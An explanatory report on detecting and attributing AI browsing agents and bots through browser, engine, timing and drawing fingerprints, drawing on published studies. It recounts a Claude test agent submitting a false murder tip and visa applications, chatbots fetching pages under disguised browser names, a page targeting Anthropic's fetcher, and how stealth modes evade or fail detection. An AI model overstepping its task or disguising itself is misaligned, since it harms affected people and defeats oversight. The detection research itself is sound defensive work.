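# Identifying AI agents on the web by browser and runtime fingerprints

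## What is a browser fingerprint, and why use one to identify an AI agent?

A browser fingerprint is a set of properties of a visitor's browser and device that a website can observe and use to infer which software, device or person made the visit. Typical properties include screen size, time zone, fonts and the number of processor cores. Few of these are unusual alone, but the combination can be rare enough to recognise. Advertisers use fingerprints to follow people from site to site, and security companies use them to tell people from bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically.

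AI browsing agents have made bots harder to recognise. In these agents, a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and carries them out in a real web browser. Site owners want to know about these visits for security, traffic statistics and sometimes billing, but many agents do not identify themselves. A fingerprint may still reveal them because it includes implementation-level signals, which are properties that result from how programmers built the software, regardless of the name it sends.

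### One visit, from connection to script

When a program, called the client, opens an airline's booking page, the airline's server first receives an IP address. Public registries list who runs the network each address belongs to, so the airline can usually tell a home broadband line from a data centre. The client then opens an encrypted connection, and its first message lists the encryption options it supports. A summary of that list is called a TLS fingerprint, after Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. JA4 is a common format for these fingerprints.

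Next the client requests the page and sends headers, which are short lines of text that give details such as a preferred language. One header, the User-Agent string, is meant to name the client's browser and operating system, but a programmer can set it to anything. The server can also log which images and scripts the client then fetches, in what order and how fast.

The page includes JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser and can send readings back to the site. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site with FingerprintJS, an open-source fingerprinting library, and turned its readings into 418 features. Their script also recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movement, which gave 50 more behavioral features. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, oddly reported a single font, Calibri, and 13 processor cores, whether its browser identified the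 operating system as Linux or macOS.

A client that never runs the script sends no such readings. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey by Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification, of 300 leaders in US financial services. Some 61% said their organisations still relied on code in the page or app to detect automation, and only 26% reported full visibility into traffic that bypassed that code.

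### Four kinds of AI visitor

The simplest AI visitor is a page fetcher, which downloads a page so that a chatbot can use it to answer a question. It has no screen or mouse, and it usually runs no scripts. Many fetchers are identified by their real names in their requests, such as ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI documents as its own, and Perplexity's Perplexity-User. A fetcher doesn't operate a browser, so it is not a browsing agent as this report uses the term, but it appears in the same server logs.

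An extension such as Claude for Chrome works inside the browser that a person already has. It inherits that person's fonts, screen, home internet address and signed-in accounts, which is why Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Its runtime (the browser build, operating system and machine) is also the user's own, so fonts and processor cores describe the user's setup whether or not Claude is clicking.

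A dedicated agentic browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet, also runs on the user's machine. Because the browser is a distinct product, a site has more to look for. But a person and an agent can take turns in the same window, and they then share the same fingerprint.

The remaining kind is a browser that runs in a provider's cloud, such as ChatGPT Agent or Meta's Manus. Its connection tends to come from a data centre, and many customers' visits come from near-identical machines. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that 99.3% of sampled requests from Meta's newer agent Muse came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Abu-Fadel.

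DataDome also counted 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse made about four fifths of the September requests. That share probably overstates cloud agents' dominance, because DataDome counts only the agents it recognises, and extensions on home computers are the hardest to recognise.

### The layers of software behind a visit

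"Which agent was this?" can have six different answers, depending on the layer in question.

| Layer | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | The code that draws pages and runs their scripts | Blink, the engine in Chromium |
| Browser build | A particular browser product and version | Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas |
| Automation layer | The software that lets a program operate a browser | Playwright, the Chrome DevTools Protocol |
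| Harness | The program that shows pages to the model and turns its decisions into browser actions | The code of Browser Use or Skyvern, two open-source agents |
| Model | The language model that makes the decisions | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Operator | The person or organisation that set the task | A shopper, a laboratory, a thief |

The browser engine does little to distinguish agents from each other or from people. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested ran on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and many people's browsers are built on it too. The automation layer and the harness are more promising, because they differ between products and act directly on the page. Skyvern, for instance, works through Playwright, while Browser Use has its own interface to the Chrome DevTools Protocol. The model acts on the page only through the harness and automation layer.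 It specifies the text for a field, for example, and they determine which key presses, if any, enter it. Two models in one harness can therefore look much alike. How many of these layers a fingerprint can identify is a question for later evidence.

### Detection, attribution and the numbers that describe them

Detection means determining whether a visit is automated, while attribution means determining which software made the visit, or whose software it was. Detection is enough for a site that wants to slow down password guessing on its sign-in page. A publisher that charges AI companies for each page they take needs attribution to know which company to bill.

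How much a single attribute contributes to either task depends on how its values are distributed among visitors. Entropy measures this in bits. If the values occur with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. If four time zones each have a quarter of a site's visitors, the entropy is 2 bits, and learning a visitor's time zone cuts 1,000 candidates to 250. If instead 97% of visitors share one zone and the other three zones have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. But learning that a visitor is in a particular rare zone provides 6.6 bits, because it rules out 99% of candidates. Similarly, an attribute that is nearly useless on average can still expose a particular product, such as an agent with 13 processor cores and one font.

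High entropy alone does not make an attribute good at telling agents apart either. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude for Chrome produced two fingerprints, each in half of its visits, which is exactly one bit of entropy. But that bit only identified the laptop in use, because the two fingerprints corresponded to the two operating systems on which the researchers ran the agent, and other agents on the same machines produced them too.

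The make-up of a test matters as much as the attributes. In a closed-set test, every visitor belongs to a known class. Wang and colleagues' classifier, for example, must label every visit as one of seven agents or "human". Muse, which appeared in September 2026, is not among those agents, so the classifier would mislabel a visit from Muse however good it was. Live websites are always open-set, meaning that visitors may belong to unknown classes. An open-set test includes such visitors and gives credit for the answer "none of these".

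Results usually come as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose ten visits come from Comet, and a classifier labels eight visits "Comet", six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1. Because F1 depends on the mix of visits in the test, a high score on a balanced set of agents is a poor guide to false alarms on a site where nearly all visitors are human.

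### Why the declared name fails in both directions

Fingerprinting is needed because the User-Agent string is unreliable. One reason is that agents pass as ordinary browsers, often without any intent to deceive. For example, an agent running as an extension in a user's Chrome sends Chrome's string because the browser is Chrome.

Other cases are harder to excuse. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) put up 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every distinct visitor different details, such as a different home town. They counted each new combination of User-Agent string and network as a distinct visitor. Two months later they began asking 22 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that repeated one visitor's details had evidently received the copy served to that visitor. The researchers found evidence linking 18 of the 22 chatbots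 to specific visitors, and six of those 18 repeated details from copies served to visitors with generic browser names. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched visits under eight different browser and app names, and the researchers infer that it rotates through a long list, possibly to avoid bot detection.

The experiment covered only page fetching for chatbots, so it does not show how often agents that click and type send a generic name. Ten of the 18 systems also returned content that the site had served to search-engine crawlers such as Googlebot. The AI company may not have visited the site to get that content, and if it didn't, no fingerprint could identify it there.

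*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes traffic from full browsers on a telephone company's site. The traffic began the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, and within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in carts, while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but its share of this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of cloud browsers. This is strong evidence of a single operator, but the evidence that the operator was the newly launched agent is mostly the timing of the launch.

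Attackers can also pose as an AI agent by using its name. Over one week in October, according to the same article, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent for consumers. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk (credential stuffing). The figure comes from Cequence, a vendor that sells protection against such attacks, and is hard for an outsider to check because Pogorelec names neither the marketplace nor the agent. Cequence put the volume at about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits it counted across five industries that week. It advises watching what a session does, and a session that only ever fails to sign in looks suspicious even without a fingerprint. The case is therefore good evidence against trusting names, but it doesn't show whether fingerprints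 would have done better.

It is uncertain how common such impersonation is. In Fingerprint's survey, 79% of the financial leaders said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. While 95% were confident they could tell genuine assistants from impostors, only 45% reported catching and stopping the fakes in real time. These figures are executives' answers to a company with a product to sell, and they don't measure what share of visits involve impersonation. A site cannot simply block every visitor with an agent's name, because that would also shut out legitimate assistants, and 40% of respondents said their main fear was losing customers this way.

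An agent that identifies itself honestly also makes itself easier to target. Willison (2026) describes an attack page that was designed to extract personal data from Anthropic's fetcher and appeared only to clients with "Claude-User" in the User-Agent string. A cryptographic signature on each request would stop others from impersonating an agent, but it would not help identify an agent that doesn't give its name.

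### What could the Philadelphia police site have known?

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test that Anthropic was running in July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it sent a tip about "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

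The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting "a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, according to a New York Times report cited in Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

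Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune gives the browser, the automation layer or the network address behind the tip, so what the site could have observed is partly conjecture. If the test ran on rented servers, the tip would have come from a data-centre address. That is odd for a witness to a local murder, though a nervous witness using a privacy service can look the same. If the harness drove a standard Chromium browser, the User-Agent string probably looked like an ordinary user's. A script on the form page could also have recorded how the text was entered. Human typing is slow and irregular, while several of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested paste the text or fill the whole field in one step. Together, these signs might well have supported the judgement "probably automated".

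Identifying Anthropic would have been much harder. Someone can match a fingerprint to a product only after recording that product's fingerprint, and outsiders don't have access to a laboratory's internal test harness. To the police site, the agent was an open-set visitor, one whose fingerprint was not among those already recorded. Even a perfect match to the harness would not by itself have identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 or revealed which company was running the test. Detecting the agent would have given the police a reason to discard the tip, but they had in effect already done that. They still would not have known whom to contact, and for that they depended on Anthropic's own review.

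A fingerprinting script on that page would also have fingerprinted every real witness who used the form, including those who left their names off because they were afraid.

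## Why does a browser that lies about its name still give itself away?

Changing the User-Agent string doesn't change the rest of the browser. The code that draws pages and runs scripts still has the functions, quirks and bugs of the browser's real version. A website can test for these and compare the results with the declared name. This works well for detecting software that imitates a different browser, but it reveals much less about an agent that runs ordinary Chrome under Chrome's own name.

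### Where browser engines differ

Browser makers follow common standards, including ECMAScript, which defines JavaScript. But the standards leave many details open, and no engine follows them perfectly.

Browsers differ in which functions and properties they have, and this is the easiest difference to test. Makers add features at different times, and some features never spread beyond one browser, so their presence or absence narrows down the version. In 2012, for example, the privacy extension Torbutton made Firefox 14 on Linux identify itself as Firefox 10 on Windows. It didn't remove several properties that Mozilla had introduced in versions 11 to 14, so a script that found them could rule out version 10.

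The order in which a browser lists its properties can also help identify it. Scripts read these properties from an object named `navigator`, and around 2012 their order was enough to tell Firefox, Internet Explorer, Opera and Chrome apart, whatever name each one sent. Chrome's order even differed between Mac and Linux.

The wording of error messages can also reveal which browser is running. ECMAScript specifies what kind of error a faulty instruction must produce, but not the wording. If a script tries to read a property of an empty value, Chrome's message says "cannot read properties of null", while Safari's says "null is not an object". A Chromium browser that sends Safari's name will still produce Chrome's wording unless someone has changed that too.

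### From failed tests to automatic comparison

JavaScript engines also make different mistakes. Mulazzani, Reschl and colleagues (2013), in *Fast and Reliable Browser Identification with JavaScript Engine Fingerprinting*, used test262, the official suite that tests whether an engine follows the ECMAScript standard. The January 2012 version had 11,148 tests for desktop browsers. Opera 11.64 failed only four, while Internet Explorer 9 failed almost 400.

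Running the whole suite took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, which is far too long for a page visit. But a site needs only the few tests on which the likely browsers disagree. Three tests are enough for the four browsers in the researchers' example:

| Browser | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera 11.64 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Firefox 12 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Internet Explorer 9 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
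| Chrome 20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The site runs test A first. If the browser fails, it must be Opera or Firefox, and test B decides between them. If it passes, test C separates Internet Explorer from Chrome. In the best case, each test halves the candidates, so identifying one of *n* browsers takes about log₂ *n* tests, or four for 16 browsers. Mulazzani and colleagues collected results for more than 150 combinations of browser and operating system, and their method took under 200 milliseconds per visitor. An earlier method, which timed how fast browsers ran benchmark programs, took 190 seconds.

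The method can identify only browsers in a fixed set, so any unknown browser that passes tests A and C is classified as Chrome. The researchers suggested adding each new browser to the set as it appears, which requires ongoing testing.

Earlier work had to start from a test suite that other people had written. *JavaScript Template Attacks* (Schwarz, Lackner and Gruss, 2019) instead uses a script to find differences between systems automatically. The script starts from `window`, the object through which a page's scripts can reach everything else, and records every property it can find. It does this several times on each system and discards values that change between runs. The result is a large grid with a row for each property and a column for each system. Any row whose values differ between columns reveals something about the system, even if nobody understands why they differ.

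The researchers found such rows in Firefox, Chrome, Edge and the mobile version of Tor Browser, which is designed to make all its users look alike. The rows revealed the operating system, the type of processor, the exact browser version and which privacy extensions were in use. Some of those extensions revealed more information than they concealed. The script reads properties but doesn't work out how to call functions that need particular inputs, so the grid has gaps. Like the earlier method, this one depends on systems that someone has already recorded. Still, it made new differences easy to find, both for attackers and for browser makers who want to remove them.

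### Checking browser versions on a busy site

Account theft gave companies a practical reason to run such tests. A thief who buys a stolen password can often also buy a description of the victim's browser and load both into a "fraud browser", which can imitate many other browsers. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to detect fraud browsers at a large financial company, which the paper calls FinOrg. The company allowed at most 100 milliseconds and one kilobyte of data per visitor. FingerprintJS was fast enough but collected about 23 kilobytes.

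The researchers saved space by counting properties instead of listing them. JavaScript groups related functions and properties in shared templates called prototypes. For example, the Element prototype defines what every item on a page can do. Its number of properties changes as browser makers add and remove features. The team took 1,006 prototype names from Mozilla's web developer documentation, counted the properties in many releases of Chrome, Firefox and Edge, and kept the 200 counts that varied most. They added 313 yes-or-no tests for particular properties from earlier research, for a total of 513 candidate features.

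FinOrg then ran the script on a shopping platform, and most of the candidates were unsuitable. In a sample from one day, 186 had the same value for everyone. Others varied for reasons unrelated to deception. The DuckDuckGo extension adds two properties to Chrome's Element prototype, and a Firefox user who disables one browser feature can reduce some counts to zero. The final set had 28 features: 22 counts and six yes-or-no tests.

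The researchers trained the system on 205,000 logged-in sessions from March to mid-July 2023, covering 113 browser releases. After removing 172 outliers, they condensed the 28 features into seven combined measures that kept more than 98.5% of the variation. They then sorted the data into 11 groups, a number they chose, using *k*-means clustering, which puts each item in the group whose average is closest. They did not use the User-Agent strings for sorting. For example, one group contained Chrome and Edge 110 to 113, and another contained Firefox 101 to 114.

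To check a new visit, the system finds the group that best fits the visitor's features and compares it with the declared browser. If the group contains no browser from the same maker, the visit gets a risk factor of 20. Otherwise, the risk factor is the difference between the declared version and the closest version from that maker in the group, divided by 4 and rounded down. For example, a visitor that declares Chrome 112 but has the features of Chrome 69 to 89 gets a risk factor of 5, because the difference is 23 versions.

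Kalantari and colleagues report a clustering accuracy of 99.6%, the share of sessions that landed in the same group as most others with the same User-Agent string. This figure does not measure how much fraud the system caught. Nobody knew which of the 205,000 sessions came from fraud browsers, so the sessions could not yield a false positive rate.

FinOrg's records of suspected account takeovers offer a rough check on the system's flags. FinOrg linked 2% of the 897 flagged sessions to a takeover within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions. Among sessions with a risk factor above 4, the share was 5.83%. The percentages also imply that the system flagged only about 18 of roughly 880 takeover sessions. The system could still be good at detecting false browser names, because a thief can use an ordinary browser.

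In a separate test, the researchers created 53 disguised profiles in four fraud browsers, and the system flagged 41 of them. Its success rate ranged from 67% for Sphere to 84% for Octo Browser. It mostly missed profiles whose declared version fell in the same group as the fraud browser's real engine, a weakness that comes from using a deliberately coarse fingerprint. In return, each check took 6 milliseconds and used one kilobyte, and only 0.3% of the fingerprints were unique to one session, so they were of little use for tracking people.

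The system also went out of date quickly. It sorted new releases correctly for about three and a half months, until Firefox 119 arrived in late October 2023 with a much-changed Element prototype. The system put 98.57% of Firefox 119 sessions in a group that contained only Chrome and Edge. Under the formula above, almost every honest user of the new Firefox would have received the maximum risk factor. The researchers had scheduled checks on new releases to catch such changes, and one showed that the system needed retraining.

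Engine fingerprinting cannot catch a fraud browser that runs the engine named in its User-Agent string, because the test looks for a mismatch between the two. In 2013, Mulazzani and colleagues argued that an engine fingerprint was hard to fake because nobody could easily put one browser's engine inside another. A decade later, Kalantari and colleagues examined AdsPower, a fraud browser that switched to a matching engine whenever its user picked a new name.

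### Looking for contradictions within a visit

An engine test is one form of consistency checking, in which a site compares the values a visitor's browser reports to see whether they could all be true. Other checks don't involve the engine. For example, every iPhone has a touch screen, so if a browser claims to run on an iPhone but reports no touch screen, the site can conclude that somebody has changed something, even without knowing which value is false.

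*Fp-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) looked for the inconsistencies that privacy tools introduce when they alter a browser's fingerprint to protect people from tracking. It argued that earlier evaluations had neglected how much a tool reveals by its presence. If one visitor in 1,000 uses a particular tool, detecting it provides about 10 bits of information, which may be more than the tool removed by changing the screen size. Detecting a bot's disguise can likewise help identify the bot.

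A browser can give itself away by reporting two different versions. Suppose a visitor's User-Agent header names Chrome 120, and the server stores that value when the request arrives. The page's script then reads version 145 from `navigator.userAgentData`, a newer property through which Chromium browsers report their brand and version. One installation cannot be both, so something has replaced at least one value. The header is more likely to be false because it is easier to change, and many tools offer a setting for it.

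The site could confirm this by testing for a function that was added to Chromium between the two versions. If the function exists, the browser is not version 120. This test would still work if the visitor's software had made the two version numbers match.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) examined Crawl4AI, an open-source program that collects web pages for language models. It was running Chromium 145 but sent an older default version number in its header. This mismatch alone shows only that someone altered the header, which a person with a browser extension might also do. But if many installations send the same outdated version number, that number helps identify Crawl4AI.

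### How much do consistency rules catch?

Hand-written rules of this kind can cover only the contradictions that somebody has thought of. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched for contradictions systematically. The researchers bought visits from 20 sellers of fake web traffic, who promised "realistic" visitors to people wanting to inflate their audience figures. They gave each seller a different secret address on their site, so they knew that every recorded visit was automated and which seller had supplied it. From September to November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each one.

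Many of the bots had changed their fingerprints badly. iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions, but visitors with an iPhone's User-Agent string reported 83. Of the ten resolutions most likely to get such a visitor past DataDome, nine did not exist on any real iPhone. Some bots also had time zones that did not match their IP addresses. One seller promised European visitors, and 99.83% of its requests had IP addresses consistent with Europe, but only 56% had a matching time zone in the browser.

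To turn such clashes into rules, the researchers grouped related attributes, such as those describing the screen, and counted how many values of one attribute appeared with each value of another. A real device model has few configurations, so a model with an unusually large number probably included fakes. Starting with the values that appeared in the most combinations, they picked out the impossible pairs and wrote a rule for each. They also compared requests over time. Two requests with the same cookie, a small identifier that the site stores in the browser, should come from one device, so the number of processor cores should not change between them.

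| Method | Bots caught with DataDome | Bots caught with BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With rules for contradictions within a request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With rules for changes over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With both sets of rules | 76.88% | 70.86% |

DataDome alone missed 44.56% of the requests, and adding the rules reduced this to 23.12%, a cut of 48.11%. BotD's misses fell from 52.93% to 29.14%, a cut of 44.95%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two original miss rates, but only the order given here fits the cuts.) Almost all the gain came from detecting contradictions within a single request. This helps sites because bots can evade comparisons over time by deleting their cookies.

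The rules lost less than half a percentage point when the researchers wrote them from 80% of the requests and tested them on the other 20%. But both parts came from the same sellers, so the test doesn't show how the rules would do against a new one. Even among these sellers, results varied greatly. For the smallest, which sent 382 requests, the rules raised DataDome's detection rate only from 2.88% to 7.59%. Some disguises evidently contained few contradictions that the rules could find.

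The researchers also invited students to visit the site. The rules correctly passed 96.84% of their 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged the other 70 or so. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that students had been trying out tools that change the User-Agent string, which is plausible but unconfirmed. In a further test with privacy tools, the rules flagged every request from Tor Browser because its reported time zone did not match the location of its IP address. They also flagged some requests from Brave, which varied the reported memory and number of cores while keeping the same cookie. Visits with Safari or with two popular ad blockers raised no alarms. Because rules like these detect alteration, they can also flag people who alter their fingerprints for good reasons.

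### Why "stealth" can make an agent easier to recognise

Several agent products offer a "stealth" mode meant to help them pass as ordinary visitors. Fayolle and colleagues sent six AI browsing agents to sites with various defences, with and without stealth modes where available. They concluded that stealth often made agents easier to detect.

Crawl4AI is the clearest example. In its ordinary mode, it passed reCAPTCHA v3, Google's invisible bot test, and Turnstile, a similar test from Cloudflare, but it failed both in stealth mode. Stealth mode changed the User-Agent string and gave false information about which site the visitor came from, producing combinations that were rare among people. It also reported the browser's permission to show notifications as "default", which is not one of the standard answers. A rare wrong answer like this can show which product is running, as well as that the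 visitor is a bot.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode did pass Cloudflare's free bot-blocking service, which had stopped the ordinary mode. Browser Use's stealth mode failed two tests that its ordinary cloud mode passed, but contradictions in the browser were probably not the reason. The researchers found no notable difference between the two modes' browser fingerprints, but about 98% of the stealth visits came from network addresses classed as hosting providers, compared with 2% of the ordinary cloud visits. Stealth backfired for both products, but only Crawl4AI's case is good evidence that a poor disguise gives software away.

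Stanley (2026), in *Bot Forensics*, reports a similar pattern among bots that security companies send to inspect suspicious websites. Anti-detection measures rarely hid these bots, and the particular mix of measures often identified the bot. For example, some bots add random errors to images that a page asks the browser to draw, so a site that requested the same image twice received two different results. Stanley sells audits to bot operators and so has an interest in saying that their disguises fail, but the mechanism matches what the academic studies found.

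Even so, Stanley advises operators to use such measures, because without them a bot may be trivial to recognise as an automated browser. A disguise can thus make a bot harder to detect but easier to attribute to its operator. This may hurt sites that only want to slow down bots but help those that want to know whose bots they are.

### When would a disguise work?

A disguised browser gives itself away when it changes some properties and leaves related ones alone. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules would miss a bot whose altered properties all agreed with each other. They expect such consistency to remain difficult because a fingerprint has many attributes with subtle links between them. That expectation is reasonable for software that patches a few values in a finished browser, but weaker for a browser whose makers build the changes into its code, or for one that switches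 to the engine matching the browser it claims to be, as AdsPower did.

Tor Browser takes another approach and gives every user the same values. This hides differences between its users but makes the group easy to recognise. Random values make it harder to link one visit to the next, but they can produce impossible combinations or change when they should not. Some privacy tools reduce such changes by keeping the values stable on each site and varying them only between sites.

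An odd combination of reported browser attributes is a useful sign of a bot only while few people's browsers show it. If a widely used browser began to vary its reported hardware by default, sites would have to drop any detection rules this triggered or challenge many of their customers. Venugopalan and colleagues make this point about Brave, whose market share they put at about 1%.

Sites can respond by collecting more attributes, including physical traits of the hardware that software cannot easily change. This would make a consistent disguise harder to build, but the same traits could identify individual people. Agent makers can also adapt. Fayolle and colleagues saw several products change noticeably during their four-month study, so their findings about particular stealth modes may already be out of date.

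The simplest way to avoid contradictions is to run a normal browser on a normal computer and leave the information it reports unaltered. This costs more than sending disguised requests from a rented server, but many AI agents already work this way for reasons unrelated to evasion.

### Agents that run ordinary Chrome

All six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested ran on Chromium or a browser built on it, as did the agents in Wang and colleagues' study. An engine test on such an agent correctly identifies Chromium. If the User-Agent string also names a Chromium browser of the right version, there is no mismatch to find.

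Engine tests were more informative when browsers used a wider variety of engines. Of the four browsers in the 2013 example, Internet Explorer has since disappeared and Opera has adopted Chromium. Microsoft also rebuilt Edge on Chromium, and in Kalantari and colleagues' data, each version of Edge from 79 onwards fell in the same group as the Chrome version with the same number. Their 28 features could not distinguish Edge from the matching version of Chrome, so they could hardly distinguish Chrome controlled by a person from Chrome controlled by an agent.

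Products that share an engine can still differ. The same researchers found a version of Brave that sent the same User-Agent string as Chrome 111 but had different property counts in some prototypes. Similar differences from Chrome might identify a dedicated agentic browser if its makers added or removed features that scripts can see.

An extension such as Claude for Chrome gives a site even less evidence, because the engine, version and declared name are all those of the user's own browser. A site can recognise such an agent only by what the automation layer and the harness add to the page and how they act on it.

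## What do timing and graphics output reveal about the machine?

An agent that runs ordinary Chrome on a rented server may pass every engine test, but the server still differs from a laptop. It is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and it may have no graphics chip. A website can look for these differences by giving the browser a task and measuring how long it takes or checking the exact picture it draws. The pauses between an agent's actions are separate evidence, because they depend more on the model and harness than on the computer.

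### Comparing relative speeds

A script times the browser by reading the clock before and after running a short program. One duration is of little use on its own, because a fast computer finishes everything sooner. The script therefore runs several programs and compares their durations.

Suppose three programs take 10, 20 and 70 milliseconds. Dividing each time by the total gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and a computer that is twice as fast at everything gives the same proportions. The site calculates the distance between these proportions (*x*ᵢ) and each stored profile (*y*ᵢ), using *d* = √Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)². If browser A's profile is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, the distance is 0.07. If browser B's is 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the distance is 0.37, so A is the better match.

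The proportions differ between browsers because engine makers have sped up some operations more than others. They also differ between processors. Every modern JavaScript engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a script into the processor's own instructions while the script runs, and some processors run particular sequences of instructions faster than others.

Mowery, Bogenreif and colleagues (2011), in *Fingerprinting Information in JavaScript Implementations*, timed 39 programs, most of them from standard browser speed tests. They ran each program five times and kept the shortest time, because other work on the computer can only slow a browser down. The whole set took 190.8 seconds in Firefox 3.6, including about 156 seconds of pauses that let the browser settle. They left one program out of the comparison because it was so slow that its time overwhelmed the others.

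The timings came from 1,015 paid participants. The method identified the browser family correctly 98.2% of the time and the version 79.8% of the time, and most of the errors confused one version of Chrome with another. Among Firefox 3.6 users, it identified the type of processor only 45.3% of the time, and over half of those errors confused two closely related Intel product lines. The browser figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers built each profile from up to ten participants and then scored the same participants again. The processor result was the weakest of the three, but it matters more for recognising agents because an engine test can identify the browser far faster.

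### Recognising a virtual machine

Criminals have a reason to detect virtual machines, because security companies often use them to visit suspicious websites. A malicious site that recognises one can show it harmless content. *Tick Tock* (Ho, Boneh and colleagues, 2014) showed that ordinary JavaScript was enough to detect a virtual machine.

Their script first timed a baseline operation that should run equally well on real and virtual machines, such as repeatedly writing text into the page. It then timed an operation that virtualisation might slow, such as passing data between the processor and the graphics chip, and divided the second time by the first. Background work that slows both operations equally does not affect this ratio. The researchers tried six such operations, including saving data in the browser and starting parallel threads.

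Ho and colleagues compared real Windows computers with VMware virtual machines, using Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer. They loaded each test 100 times in each of 18 environments. They counted a test as successful if the average ratios for real and virtual machines differed significantly and the ranges within one standard deviation of each average did not overlap. Every combination of browser and Windows version had at least three successful tests, although the clock measured only whole milliseconds. Even with a successful test, if the ratios follow a bell curve and the two ranges barely miss each other, a cut-off between them misjudges about 16% of visits from real machines and about 16% from virtual ones.

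The experiment also covered only one maker's virtual machines. Antoine Vastel pointed out in his 2019 doctoral thesis that nobody had evaluated the tests on the large public clouds, and that changes in browsers might have affected them. *detecting bots with browser red pills* (2021), a blog post that quotes the thesis, describes an attempt to adapt the tests to Amazon's Lambda service, but its author never finished the work. The author expected some operations to be unusually slow on Lambda because bot operators rent as little computing power as they can.

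Scripts could once recognise certain virtual machines without comparing speeds, by working out the frequency of an internal Windows counter. Klein (2015), in *Web-based VM detection and coarse-grained fingerprinting*, found that this worked in Internet Explorer, Edge and some versions of Firefox.

### Drawing challenges

A busy computer takes longer to draw a picture, but the picture should come out the same. It does vary slightly between kinds of computer, because browsers, operating systems and graphics hardware differ in how they smooth edges and shape letters. In *Picasso*, Bursztein, Malyshev and colleagues (2016) used these differences at Google to check whether visitors' devices matched their declared type.

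Picasso's server sends the browser a random number, a number of rounds and a picture size. The random number determines the shapes, colours and positions. In each round, the browser draws a shape on a hidden canvas and computes a hash from the picture and the previous round's hash. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The server looks up the final hash in a list of hashes from known kinds of device. If a visitor claims to be using an iPhone but returns a hash typical of desktop Linux, the claim is false.

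An attacker could beat a fixed challenge by copying the answer from a real iPhone, so the server needs a steady supply of new challenges. It can't calculate the answers itself. Instead, it sends each visitor one challenge with a known answer and others without. If the visitor gets the known one right, and enough other visitors agree on the rest, the server adds those answers to its list. This works only for a service with a huge number of visitors, though such a service could run the checks for smaller sites.

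In February 2015, Google tested Picasso on 52 million clients over two weeks. It distinguished every combination of browser and operating system family without error, but it often confused neighbouring versions. Bursztein and colleagues had no independent record of the true devices, so they relied on the User-Agent string and scored only groups of at least 10,000 clients that shared both a string and an answer. The error-free result therefore excludes small fleets of unusual machines.

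The trial also caught two password-guessing campaigns that used various false browser names. Drawings from both matched PhantomJS, a browser without a visible window, running on Linux on Amazon's cloud machines. One campaign came directly from Amazon's network. The other came through intermediary computers in North America, Europe and Russia, so the drawings revealed cloud machines that its network addresses had hidden. This is relevant to AI agents because Fayolle and colleagues found that Skyvern and Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode also reached their sites through home internet addresses.

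ChatGPT Agent declared Linux on some visits and macOS on others, and a drawing challenge might also show which declaration was true. In an earlier Google sample of about 272,000 visitors, drawn text always distinguished Linux from Mac OS X.

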